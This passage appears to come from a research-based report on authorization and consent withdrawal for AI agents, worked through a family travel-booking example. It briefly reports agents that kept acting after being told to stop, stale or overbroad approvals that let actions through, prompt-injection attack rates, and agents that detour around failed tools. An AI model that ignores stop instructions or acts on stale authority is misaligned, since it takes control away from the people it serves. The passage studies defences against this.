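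In a second test, the researchers changed a permission or a fact just before the agent's action and let each method make a limited number of approval requests. With up to four requests, the graph completed 91.7% of cases safely. A method that cancelled every permission after each change completed 37.5%, because it used up its requests on things that hadn't changed. A method that kept relying on old approvals made unsafe changes in 702 cases. The test used no language model and checked only that the graph's rules do what their designers intended, on cases those designers wrote.

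The first test is better evidence, although it has limits too. A model played the user, each task ran only once, and two AI reviewers judged whether each change was safe, with a person settling disagreements. Chance could explain a difference of a few runs, but not a fall from 75 to 8.

The hardest part of using the graph is left to the developer, who has to write down, for every tool, which facts matter, what depends on what, and which consequences need separate approval. If the developer forgets to link the payment to the baggage fee, the graph will show a $390 fare with a $60 bag as permitted. Airlines and shops have a manageable number of such rules, but there is no ready-made list for an assistant that may do anything on a person's computer.

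The published version also takes permissions only from the user. To handle Luis and Rosa, each authority node would have to name the person who can change it, and the system would need a way to check that a message came from that person. The graph also doesn't update by itself when the fare changes. Somebody has to decide when the agent rechecks the fare, and even if it checks just before paying, the airline could change the price before the payment goes through.

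### Keeping old permissions without using them

If an agent deletes a permission once it goes stale, it can't explain what it did while the permission was in force. If Luis asks why a car-hire company has his passport number, the answer depends on what he or Ana had said by noon. A company that relied on his consent also has to be able to prove that he gave it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory that keeps old entries and marks each entry as active, in need of verification, kept only as history, or superseded by a newer one. When a new fact arrives, a language model identifies the entry that the fact replaces. The system then follows the links from that entry and changes the state of whatever depended on it. In their example, a hotel sells out. The old note that it has rooms is superseded, the claim that it suits the trip needs verification, and the decision to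 book it becomes history. A note that doesn't depend on the availability of rooms stays active, even if its wording closely resembles the others.

PACMI got 3 of 300 test questions wrong, while the best alternative got 29 wrong. A system that overwrote its old memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it no longer had the answers. This supports keeping old entries.

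The test provides weaker evidence that following the links helps. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of three, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions in questions had a much larger effect, raising errors on questions with such assumptions from three to 50 out of 100. Each case had only six old memories and one short chain of links, so the model usually received all the relevant entries and could work out the consequences itself. Following the links may help more in a memory with thousands of entries, but nobody has yet shown this for PACMI.

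PACMI and the authorization graph both trace what a change affects, and both need someone to supply the links. PACMI uses links added by hand and describes deriving them from ordinary text as an unsolved problem. The two systems use the result differently. PACMI answers questions, so it can rank an entry that needs verification slightly lower and still use it. An agent shouldn't treat a permission that way. It can reasonably choose a restaurant for Luis from a doubtful memory of his favourite, but it shouldn't rely on a doubtful permission to send his passport number until he has confirmed it.

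PACMI may show the model old entries with a label, but an outdated statement can mislead a model even when the current one appears beside it. The permission store can instead keep the full history for people who need to check it and give the agent only the permissions in force.

### Consent records are personal data too

A record of who agreed to what helps protect people's privacy, but it can also reveal a lot about them. Luis's entry shows where he is going, when he will be away from home and which companies he doesn't trust. If someone lets an agent send documents to a fertility clinic, the entry reveals the treatment even if it contains none of the documents.

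Even without the record, the agent would still have the conversations in which people gave or refused consent, and those contain far more than the few fields in the table. But it would have no reliable way to know that Luis had said no. The objection is stronger when it concerns how much the record holds, who can read it and how long it lasts. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their audit records contain user data and need explicit rules on access and retention.

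Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing some identifiers with keyed hashes, codes computed with a secret key. The same identifier always produces the same code, so a program can match two entries without displaying what they refer to, and someone who steals the records without the key learns less. The provider still has the key, so the coded entries remain personal data under the GDPR. A hash can't replace text that someone needs to read, such as Luis's exact words, so Shah and Kathrotia would encrypt that text or restrict access to it.

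However, their design would also keep any stretch of conversation that fed into a lasting memory for as long as that memory exists, so that an auditor can trace where it came from. For consent, the message that states it is normally enough. The provider can keep "only for the flight" and its date without the forty messages around it, in which the family discusses Rosa's divorce.

Luis should be able to see and correct his own entry, and the provider shouldn't use his refusals to work out what to sell him. After the trip, the provider can delete its record of the agent's bookings once it no longer needs them as proof. Luis's limit should stay on record longer, so that the agent doesn't save his number again from the old email in Ana's inbox.

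## When should permission be checked, and what can a check guarantee?

A permission record is useful only if a program reads it at the right moment, so a designer has to choose when to check as well as what to record. The store might hold Luis's limit, correctly dated and linked to his message, but the agent could still send his passport number to a car-hire company because it last checked the store at noon, before the limit was recorded.

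### At the start, at each step or at the commit point

The simplest design checks permission once, when the user clicks something like "allow this agent to use tools", and the permission lasts for the whole session. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), a draft of a possible internet standard, warns that this kind of consent goes stale when a policy or a destination changes. The consent also covers none of the details of a call, so approval of a search can serve as approval of a money transfer.

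Surapani and colleagues argue for checking permission at every tool call instead, including calls that only read data. They base this on complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every access at the moment of use.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a program that works this way. Before each tool call, it fetches the current facts from the service's own database and checks the call against written rules. A claim on a web page that the customer has already agreed has no effect on the result. A customer's confirmation applies to one exact proposal and one version of the facts, and the agent can use it only once.

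In simulated customer-service tasks, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. When each refusal included the broken rule and a hint, task completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which was not a significant change. In a second benchmark, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had let the agents read the customer's records but not change anything, so the missing permissions probably caused most of that drop, rather than the checking.

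Checking permission at each call is not enough, because a call may start something that finishes later. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a message can sit in a queue after someone withdraws approval for it, and that a sub-agent can keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. A retry can also repeat an action whose outcome is still unknown. A check at the commit point deals with these cases because it happens just before the system makes the change.

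| When the system checks | What it could catch in Ana's afternoon | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | A tool that Ana has never allowed | Everything that changes after nine o'clock |
| Before each step | Luis's limit, if the agent reaches the car-hire form after he sets it | A withdrawal that arrives while a payment is waiting in a queue |
| At the commit point, as part of the action | That withdrawal too, if it arrives before the payment goes through | Personal details that the agent sent out earlier in the booking |

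The earlier checks are still worth having. If Ana has already withdrawn her approval, it is better to find out before the agent spends ten minutes filling in passenger names.

### The gap between checking and acting

Suppose Ana has approved a $380 flight and changes her mind while the agent is paying for it.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5:02:10.0 | The agent asks the permission store whether Ana approves the purchase. The answer is yes. |
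| 5:02:10.3 | Ana taps "cancel" on her phone, and the store revokes the grant. |
| 5:02:10.5 | The agent sends the payment. |
| 5:02:10.9 | The airline accepts the payment and issues the ticket. |

The store's answer was true when the agent received it and false 0.3 seconds later, even though no component malfunctioned. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Checking later shortens the gap between the check and the action but does not eliminate it. A second check at 5:02:10.4 would have caught Ana's cancellation but would have missed one made at 5:02:10.45.

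The same gap can cause trouble even when the approval never changes. In an experiment from *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. A second session then got approval for its own change and saved a newer version of the file. When the first session's approval came through, the system rechecked the requester, the file, the type of operation and the version of the permissions. All four were valid, so it overwrote the newer version without checking whether the file had changed.

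That was a single run, so it shows only that this can happen. Comparing the file's version just before writing would have helped, but another session could still save a change between the comparison and the write.

The remedy is to make the check and the action a single indivisible operation, which programmers call atomic. A database can lock Ana's grant, confirm that it is in force, record the purchase and then release the lock. Her cancellation will take effect either before this operation, in which case the purchase fails, or after it, when the purchase has already been recorded.

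### Usage control and the "new enemy"

Computer scientists were working on permissions that change long before there were AI agents. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that traditional systems check a request before granting access and then let the access continue without further checks. They distinguished this pre-authorization from ongoing authorization, in which the system keeps checking while someone is using the resource. If the ongoing check fails, a "stopped" rule ends the use:

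stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) if onA(*s*, *o*, *r*) is false

Here *s* is the person or program, *o* is the thing it is using, *r* is the right it is exercising, and onA is the ongoing check. In one of their examples, a rule lets only ten people use a file at once. When an eleventh opens it, whoever started first loses access.

Ongoing authorization, which checks permission throughout an activity, suits activities that take time. If Ana lets her agent search her email for an hour but withdraws permission after twenty minutes, the search would end then. Park and Sandhu note that a real system would probably repeat the check at intervals or after certain events, so a system that checks every minute could let the agent read for almost another minute. Ongoing authorization is less useful for a ticket purchase, which can't be stopped partway through.

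They also allowed a use to change the facts that later checks depend on. A customer with prepaid credit may open an e-book only if the credit covers its price, and the system then deducts that price. An agent needs the same rule when two approved purchases draw on one balance.

A further difficulty for large organisations is that they keep copies of their permissions in many places. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that handles permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system stores more than two trillion access lists in data centres around the world. For speed, it answers most requests from a nearby copy, which may be slightly out of date.

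Checking access against outdated permissions can cause the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something to it. If the system checks Bob's access against a copy of the permissions from before Alice removed him, he can read text she meant to keep from him. Using the latest permissions for every request would prevent this, but it would require data centres on different continents to communicate each time.

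Zanzibar instead gives each new version of a document a token containing a timestamp. When Bob tries to open that version, the system must check permissions at least as recent as the timestamp. Alice removed him before Charlie wrote anything, so those permissions will exclude him. More than 95% of checks take under ten milliseconds.

An agent's harness could borrow this idea for sub-agents that keep their own copies of their permissions. If Luis adds his new passport number to the family's travel file at 3:05, a sub-agent shouldn't read it using permissions it copied at 2:50. But the token only limits how old a permission may be. Pang and colleagues don't require the check and the document change to happen in one transaction, so a permission could still end between them.

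### Approving what will actually happen

Even a perfectly timed check fails if it compares the wrong things. Suppose Ana approves emailing the itinerary to "family", a mailing list of five people. Someone then adds her cousin's ex-husband to the list, and the agent sends the email an hour after she approved it. A check that compares only the tool calls would pass, because the call is identical to the one she approved, but he can now learn from the email where she is staying.

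*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) describes several ways a tool can produce a broader effect than the one the user agreed to. A nickname may stand for different people, and a database search may match different rows when it runs again. A setting that the agent left blank may take a new default value, or a link to the "latest" file may lead to another file.

The paper's remedy, EffectGuard, is a program that wraps around the agent's tools. It first does a dry run, which works out what an action would do without doing it, so Ana would see the five addresses rather than the word "family". Immediately before the action runs, EffectGuard works out the effect again and lets the action proceed only if everything in it falls within what she approved. It would allow an action that now involved only four of the five addresses, but block one that included a sixth.

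Real language models proposed 1,377 valid tool calls in four simulated settings, where the tools could take actions such as sending email, deleting database rows and issuing refunds. When approval covered a tool, a session or the call's arguments, 7.8% of the proposals led to an unsafe, broader effect, compared with none when EffectGuard was used.

Two alternatives did less well than EffectGuard. Freezing the state at approval and refusing to act if it changed also prevented every unsafe effect, but it blocked harmless changes, which EffectGuard never did. Showing the user the full arguments, with nicknames replaced by addresses, was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it failed when a default value or the target of a link changed later.

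The 7.8% comes from settings that the researchers built to study this problem, so it isn't an estimate for everyday use. It also depended heavily on tool design, because tools that accept a changeable name gave many more opportunities for a broader effect than tools that require the exact item. A developer can therefore avoid part of the problem by having the email tool accept only addresses.

EffectGuard also needs a dry run that predicts the effect correctly. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) notes that a call can pass its checks and report success while making a change nobody approved. For example, a hotel booking could quietly sign Ana up for a paid loyalty scheme. The paper proposes validating the actual outcome before the agent takes its next step. Because this check comes after the effect, it can't prevent the mistake, but it can stop the agent from building on it.

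### Five conditions at the moment of commitment

Santos-Grueiro combines these concerns in commit-time authorization. He places the check in the component that makes the effect lasting, such as the database that records a ticket sale, and calls this component the sink. At the commit point, the sink must have a justification that meets five conditions.

| Condition | What must be true | For Ana's flight |
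|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Ana has approved the purchase and has not cancelled it |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The fare is the one she saw |
| Dependencies | Anything that had to happen first has happened | Luis has confirmed that he is coming |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The payment is for this flight, these passengers and this amount |
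| Eligibility | The run making the request may still act | Ana has not stopped the sub-agent that is paying |

Each fact comes from the source responsible for it. The airline supplies the fare, but only the permission store can show whether Ana has cancelled. The agent can say which approval it is relying on, but it can't itself supply the evidence.

In symbols, a justification is *J* = (*g*, *P*, *O*, *b*, *e*), with one letter for each row of the table. Let *x* be the situation at the commit point, made up of the current state of the world and the exact effect *c*. Then:

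Valid(*x*, *J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failure makes the justification invalid. The last five terms are the five conditions. Shape means that no required piece is missing, Trusted means that each piece comes from a service entitled to vouch for it, and Coherent means that all the pieces belong to the same justification.

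An action may have several possible justifications, for instance because two managers have each approved it. If *C* is the set of them, the rule is:

CTA(*x*, *C*) = ∃*J* ∈ *C*: Valid(*x*, *J*)

At least one justification in the set must be valid on its own. If one manager withdraws approval, the other's is still enough.

That rule works when one approval can replace another, but in Ana's booking, Rosa's agreement to pay can't replace Luis's agreement to share his passport number. The developer would have to require each person's consent in every justification, which the design allows. When Santos-Grueiro added a required review to one policy, the old justification stopped working and had to be replaced by a complete new one.

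### Two approvals that don't add up to one

Leaving out the Coherent condition can create an approval that nobody gave. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for an update to the work ticket at version 7, and the ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8 but later revokes it, while approval 3 stays on record.

| | Is the approval live? | Was it for the current version? |
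|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the owner revoked it | Yes, version 8 |
| A mixture of the two | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

A program that works down a checklist might check for a live approval and find approval 3, then check for an approval for version 8 and find approval 4. Both results are correct, so the program allows the update, even though the only person who approved a change to version 8 has withdrawn that approval.

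A single justification should meet every condition, but the checklist also passes when different justifications each meet only some of them. To prevent this, each piece of evidence carries the identifier of the approval it belongs to, and the sink rejects any combination of evidence with different identifiers.

Ana could create the same situation without noticing. She approves a flight that leaves at 9:00 a.m., and the airline moves it to 6:00 a.m. She approves the new time, then thinks about waking the children at three and cancels her second approval. Her first approval is still in the store, and the flight's details match the approval she canceled. The agent shouldn't treat the two together as permission to buy the ticket.

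Santos-Grueiro tested this mixture on the agent framework LangChain. The update went through when he removed the identifier check, but not when he restored it. He found the problem only in cases he constructed himself, so there is no evidence yet that a real product has failed this way.

### What happens to approvals in existing products

The 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro examined show how real approvals fail. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code, so they are better evidence about OpenClaw than about the industry.

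In the 12 cases where nothing had changed, the approval was usually less specific than the action. OpenClaw's "Allow Always" setting saved an approved program without its arguments, so the same program could later run with different ones. In another case, approval to run a command in one folder also let it run elsewhere. A flaw in Claude Code let a plugin that should have been pinned to one exact version load the contents of a branch with the same name.

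In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something changed. OpenClaw could run an approved command in a folder that had since become a link to a different folder, and it could run a queued action after the user had tightened the rules. Cursor continued to accept an approval for a tool server after an edit to the command that the server ran.

Each vendor's fix checks the specific fact that had gone wrong. Fourteen of these are facts that any commit-time policy must cover. The other three, such as the content of a script, are premises a developer would have had to think of in advance.

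The agent frameworks he inspected in October 2026 also differ in what they recheck. LangChain's approval feature matches people's decisions to waiting tool calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or the outside world before running the tool. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision just before running the tool and ties it to the exact arguments. Claude Code, according to its documentation, checks a second time where a file path leads when the agent opens the file. These last two checks each cover one of the five conditions, for one kind of tool.

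Santos-Grueiro changed something while LangChain was waiting for a person to approve an action. All 28 waiting writes went ahead without valid authority because LangChain didn't call the model again. With a commit-time check added, the system refused all 28. In the 20 refused runs that used one of the four larger models, the agents reread the current state before doing anything else, then made 19 properly authorized changes in total.

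### How much a commit-time check prevents

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, checks early for a complete justification, and the sink then repeats the decision as part of the write. To compare this with other methods, he gave an approval service and a ticket service to separate owners, then ended the approval at different moments while the ticket stayed unchanged. The table shows what happened to the update in each case, which was the same in all 15 runs.

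| What the system checked | Approval ended before the check | Approval ended just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Applied | Applied |
| The ticket's version, as part of the write | Applied | Applied |
| The approval and the ticket, shortly before the write | Refused | Applied |
| CommitGate, with a reservation from the approval service | Refused | Refused |

The third row shows the gap from Ana's timeline. The second row shows that an atomic check doesn't help if it tests the wrong fact. Every method allowed the update when the approval was valid or a new one had replaced it.

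In another test, a single service held both the approval and the data. A recheck shortly before the write let through nine of 12 unauthorized changes, while the atomic checks stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorized changes. A service that made all the checks itself, without CommitGate, did equally well. The safety comes from doing the check and the write as a single step, and CommitGate mainly saves developers from writing the same logic for each service.

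These clean results are weaker evidence than they look, because the sink and the program that scored it applied the same rule. They show that working software can enforce the rule and that weaker versions of it fail in the expected cases, but they can't show that the rule matches what a person wanted.

A check can also refuse actions unnecessarily if the developer defines the premises too broadly. When approvals depended on the whole ticket, changing a field unrelated to the action still caused refusals. In a separate test with nine harmless changes, checking only the relevant facts allowed all nine actions, while checking a counter that rose with any change to the service blocked all nine.

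### Reservations and delay

In the two-owner case, the ticket service can't lock a record that belongs to the approval service. The approval service therefore issues a reservation, a short-lived pass that works only once and only for one exact change. The ticket service uses up the pass as it makes that change.

In the table's runs, the approval ended before the approval service issued the reservation. If the approval ends afterwards, the reservation stays valid until it expires. In one test, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 that would expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, and the sink still accepted the reservation at tick 12. So with a ten-second reservation, Ana's cancellation could take about ten seconds to take effect.

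Shorter reservations reduce this delay but may expire before legitimate requests can use them. When cloud machines handled 16 requests at a time for different records, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and more than 99.6% within 300. When all 16 requests were for the same record, only one in each group succeeded, because the first change made the other 15 out of date. Rejecting those 15 is correct, but the agents that sent them would have to start again from the new version.

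With a reservation of 300 milliseconds, the gap would be too short for Ana to notice. But Santos-Grueiro ran these tests with machines in the same data-centre zone, and an airline's server on another continent would need a longer reservation.

Checking the approval, issuing the reservation and making the change typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. On average, CommitGate added less than one millisecond compared with a simpler program that made the same checks. A language model usually takes far longer than the full sequence to write its next tool call, so the delay is a poor reason to leave the check out.

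### What a check can't cover

Santos-Grueiro also wrote computer-verified proofs that every change passing through such a sink has a complete and current justification. The proofs depend on assumptions about the surrounding system, and most of the remaining risk is that those assumptions don't hold.

A policy covers only the facts its author listed. If nobody wrote down that Ana's approval assumed the whole family was travelling, the sink will still sell her six tickets after Luis drops out. Santos-Grueiro reports a dispute that may be partly about this limit. A competing paper by Shu found that a reimplementation of commit-time authorization let through 44.5% invalid changes in another system's attack tests. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink, and that the tests include requirements his rule doesn't set out to enforce.

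The check also can't stop actions that bypass it. An agent with a general-purpose browser could buy the ticket on the airline's website without using the protected payment tool. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studies agents that look for another way after something fails. Its controller checks both the new plan and the authority behind it before the agent may proceed, but its guarantees likewise don't cover tools the controller doesn't oversee or changes made by outsiders. The surest protection is to keep the card details where only the payment tool can access them, so that the agent has no other way to pay.

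The services that supply the evidence must report it accurately. If the approval service attaches approval 3 to version 8 of the ticket, the sink will accept it because all the identifiers match. When Santos-Grueiro made one component report out-of-date evidence as current, the early checks passed. For Ana's trip, the more likely problem is an ordinary mistake, such as a permission store that has recorded Ana's word as Luis's consent.

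An agent that handles personal data should treat the moment when data leave the system as a separate commit point, and check the user's permission then. When an agent books a flight for Luis, the booking has a commit point when the airline issues the ticket, but Luis loses control of his passport number earlier, when the agent submits the passenger form. Refusing the payment afterwards won't undo that disclosure.

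The last limit concerns services that belong to someone else. Ana's provider can lock its own permission store, but it can't make the airline consult that store while issuing a ticket. *Matoi* (2026) describes this problem in a pilot with GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The system checked permission immediately before sending each request, but revoking permission locally couldn't recall a request already sent, and the researchers could put no upper bound on how long GitHub might take to act.

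Many websites accept conditional requests, which make a change only if the item is still at a given version. An airline that offered this for fares could refuse Ana's payment if the price had moved from $380, but it still wouldn't know that she had cancelled. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several other designs from the same year that recheck approvals at the commit point, including one called AID-Guard. According to Santos-Grueiro, AID-Guard gets its strongest guarantee only when the provider joins the final transaction. Until airlines take part in something similar, Ana's agent can promise to check her permission up to the moment it sends the payment, but it can't promise that a cancellation one second later will stop the ticket.

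## What should an agent do when consent is withdrawn halfway?

No airline will check Ana's permission store before issuing a ticket, so when she changes her mind, some of the actions she approved that morning will already be finished or impossible for her agent to stop. What the agent should do then depends on when her withdrawal takes effect and how far each action has progressed.

### When a withdrawal takes effect

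Suppose Ana decides at 2:40 that she doesn't want the hotel, and tells her sister. At 3:00 she writes to the agent. The harness queues her message while a tool call finishes, and the model reads it at 3:02. The hotel hears about it at 3:10. Whether the agent's actions in that half-hour are authorized depends on which of these times counts as the moment Ana withdrew consent.

Under American agency law, a principal can revoke a human agent's authority even after promising not to, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it (*Restatement (Third) of Agency*, section 3.10). Ana's remark to her sister therefore doesn't end her travel agent's authority. Under section 1.04, people have notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, or have received an effective notification of it, so the travel agent must stop booking once Ana's letter arrives, even if he leaves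 it unopened.

The Restatement wasn't written for software, but the same reasoning suggests that Ana's withdrawal counts from 3:00, when her message reached the harness. The harness should then hold back every pending effect until the model has read the message, which would usually mean a delay of a few seconds. A stop button should also act on the harness directly, because a model may carry on despite messages to stop, as Summer Yue's did.

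An agent's authority can end without any message from the principal. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the airline cancels the family's flights, the agent shouldn't pay for a hotel they can't reach, even if Ana hasn't told it to stop.

Under section 3.11, the end of an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until an outsider, such as the hotel, can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. If a human assistant had arranged Ana's room all morning and added a second one at 3:05, the hotel could probably hold Ana to that booking, even though the assistant no longer had authority to make it. Quickly telling the hotel that the authority has ended is therefore polite and also protects Ana.

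Wells Fargo writes a similar delay into its terms. Under its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), a delegate's actions count as authorized until the customer has told the bank otherwise and the bank has had "reasonable opportunity to act". Its *ESIGN Consent to Use Electronic Records and Signatures (ESIGN Consent)* has the same condition when customers withdraw consent to electronic documents.

Such a delay can excuse an organisation that hasn't yet updated its systems, but not an agent that has already received notice of the withdrawal. Ana's agent should stop as soon as it gets the notice, even if others don't get it until the end of the afternoon.

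### How far each action has got

By three o'clock, different parts of the trip are in different states.

| State of the action | Example from Ana's trip | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | A hotel dinner it planned to reserve | Drop it |
| Prepared | A room upgrade in the basket, with the payment form filled in | Stop, empty the basket and delete the form |
| Sent, outcome unknown | A $60 taxi booking that timed out | Send nothing more until it knows what happened |
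| Finished and reversible | A room with free cancellation until 6:00 p.m. | Undo it if Ana has asked for that, and otherwise ask her before the deadline |
| Finished and irreversible | The family's names, which the hotel has already read | Tell Ana, and prevent further consequences where possible |

When consent is withdrawn, the agent can't just stop working, because some of the actions it has prepared will go ahead on their own. A queued payment will go out unless the agent removes it, and a hold on a room may turn into a booking at midnight. The agent has to know which of its preparations will expire if it does nothing and which will go ahead.

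An unknown outcome is the easiest state to mishandle. Zhou and Zhang point out that a lost acknowledgement can leave an agent unsure whether a service delivered its message. If the agent assumes that the taxi booking failed, Ana may pay for a taxi nobody takes. If it assumes that the booking succeeded, it may report cancelling a booking that never existed. The agent should look up the booking or ask the taxi company, and meanwhile tell Ana that it doesn't know yet. Once it knows the outcome, one of the other rows applies.

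A service's labels can mislead an agent about what is reversible. Under Wells Fargo's May terms, a customer who sent money abroad for personal purposes had 30 minutes to cancel the transfer and get a full refund, including fees. But the customer couldn't cancel a preauthorized wire marked "pending", even though that label suggests it can still be stopped. Before committing to an action, the agent should therefore find out how to cancel it and by when, and save the deadline with the permission.

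Sometimes stopping immediately would do harm. Suppose the agent is moving Luis to a later flight. It has given up his old seat but hasn't confirmed the new one when Ana writes "stop changing the flights". If the agent stops then, Luis has no seat. It should continue only until it reaches a safe point, where the task can be paused without further harm.

The agent should first try to get the old seat back, since that is closest to what Ana wants. If the old seat is gone and the new one is about to sell, the agent could place a free hold on the new seat and ask her. It shouldn't treat buying the new seat as part of the cleanup. Similarly, the doctors in *Ciarlariello* could make the patient safe after she told them to stop, but they needed new consent to finish the test.

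### Undoing is another action

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, worked out how a database could back out of a long job made up of many separate transactions. Each step *T* has a compensating step *C* that reverses its meaning. If the job stops after step *j*, the system runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The agent should undo the latest step first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Ana's agent should cancel the taxi to the hotel before it cancels the hotel, or at least make sure no taxi goes to a hotel where the family isn't staying.

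Compensation doesn't return everything to how it was before. Cancelling a seat makes it available again, but another customer may have seen a full plane in the meantime and booked elsewhere. Ana's refund may take a week, exclude the booking fee or come as a voucher.

The compensating step can also affect people who never agreed to it. If Rosa has paid for her own room at the same hotel, Ana's change of mind doesn't let the agent cancel Rosa's room. If the agent has sent Luis's itinerary to the wrong cousin, it can ask the cousin to delete the message, but it shouldn't log in to the cousin's mailbox and delete it, even if it has the password.

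So the agent should check whether the withdrawal includes an instruction to undo. "Stop looking at hotels" isn't an instruction to cancel the room it reserved that morning. Even if Ana says "Cancel the hotel," the agent may not know how much she is willing to lose.

### Ana's hotel

Say the room costs $800 for four nights. The agent paid a $200 deposit at 11:30 with Ana's approval, and the hotel will charge the remaining $600 at 6:00 p.m. At 3:00 Ana writes, "Cancel the hotel."

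If the hotel refunds the deposit for cancellations made by six, the agent doesn't need to ask Ana anything. It cancels, waits for a cancellation number and tells her when to expect her money. Until that number arrives, the agent doesn't know whether the cancellation went through.

Suppose instead that the deposit is non-refundable, but the hotel would apply it to another date. Ana may not know either fact. Her message clearly ends her consent to the $600 charge and to everything the agent was still arranging around the hotel, but she may not want to give up $200 when she could move the booking to August. The agent should stop the related work at once. Waiting costs nothing before six, so it should also ask her: "Cancelling loses your $200 deposit, but the hotel would let you use it for another date. Which would you prefer?"

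If Ana hasn't answered by a quarter to six, the agent has to decide whether to cancel. Let *q* be the chance that she would rather move the booking. If the agent cancels and she wanted to move it, she loses the $200. If it doesn't cancel and she meant what she wrote, she pays another $600 for a room she has refused. Cancelling is cheaper on average when 600(1 − *q*) > 200*q*, that is, when *q* is below 75%. After an instruction as plain as hers, the agent should cancel.

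The result would be different if she had written only "stop working on the hotel", because she wouldn't have asked the agent to cancel anything. The agent could then ask the hotel to delay the charge, a step that is easy to reverse, and keep trying to reach her.

The agent's report to Ana should include what it couldn't undo: "The hotel is cancelled, and I have the confirmation. You lost the $200 deposit. I've stopped looking for airport transfers. The hotel still has everyone's names, and I've asked it to delete them." If the agent wrote only "Done!", Ana would think it had undone everything from that morning.

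### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published rules on stopping, although they put the emphasis in different places.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes accepting correction as part of being "broadly safe". Claude shouldn't undermine a principal's ability to adjust, retrain or shut down their AI systems. It may object, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or quietly carry on. Under the constitution, Claude should also preferably raise concerns before starting a task, as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. That advice is about Claude's own doubts. It doesn't entitle an agent to finish a task after a person has stopped it, even if the agent thinks the person will regret an incomplete job.

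OpenAI relies more on agreeing the limits in advance. In September 2025 it added a section on autonomy to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It says the user and the model should agree on which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including costs and shared data, and when the model must pause. There should also be a condition, typically a time limit, after which the model stops until its approval is renewed. The Model Spec separately tells models not to make evading shutdown a goal. Unlike a rule about obeying stop messages, a time limit would protect Ana if she lost her phone and couldn't withdraw consent.

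Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control ahead of finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

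The three companies agree that if Ana tells her agent to stop, her unfinished holiday booking is no reason to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI largely let the model judge how to handle a half-completed booking. Their rules on stopping also mainly cover people with authority over the model, so an agent that followed only those rules could miss Luis's refusal.

### Reaching everything that is still running

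After Ana cancels the hotel, a sub-agent may still be looking up taxi fares to it, because her message went only to the main agent. The harness should therefore record which permission each sub-agent depends on, and stop the sub-agent directly when that permission ends. If the harness leaves this to the main agent, a sub-agent could keep running because the main agent has lost track of it.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes limiting each sub-agent to the permissions that its role needs and the agent above it also has. Software outside the model calculates this overlap, and no sub-agent can remove a restriction from higher up. Muruaga uses this to narrow permissions as work passes down the chain, but a system could also recalculate the overlap after a user withdraws consent. If the main agent lost permission to spend money on the hotel, its sub-agents would lose it too.

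Shared sub-agents complicate withdrawal. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that represents delegation as a graph and can cut a single link. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of authorization still reaches it. A sub-agent that compares ground transport for both the hotel and the flight could continue with the flight. It would still need to be told that the hotel half of its job is over, because having access to a taxi website doesn't mean it should book a taxi to the hotel.

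Results can also arrive after consent is withdrawn. If the sub-agent returns three taxi quotes at 3:04, the main agent should discard them, however good the prices are.

Scheduled jobs are easier to forget, because nothing is running when the person withdraws. The agent may have set a job for Friday that pays for the hotel's breakfast package, and on Friday a new session will start with no memory of Ana's message. Each job should store the identifier of the permission it relies on, instead of a copy of the answer "yes", and check that permission before acting. An overlooked job will then fail instead of paying.

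A cached result can remain after an agent loses access to its source, as Zhou and Zhang note. If Ana stops the agent from reading her email, it can't open the mailbox again, but it may have saved a summary of forty messages in its memory. The agent has to treat her withdrawal as covering that summary too, except for anything she tells it to keep, such as the travel dates.

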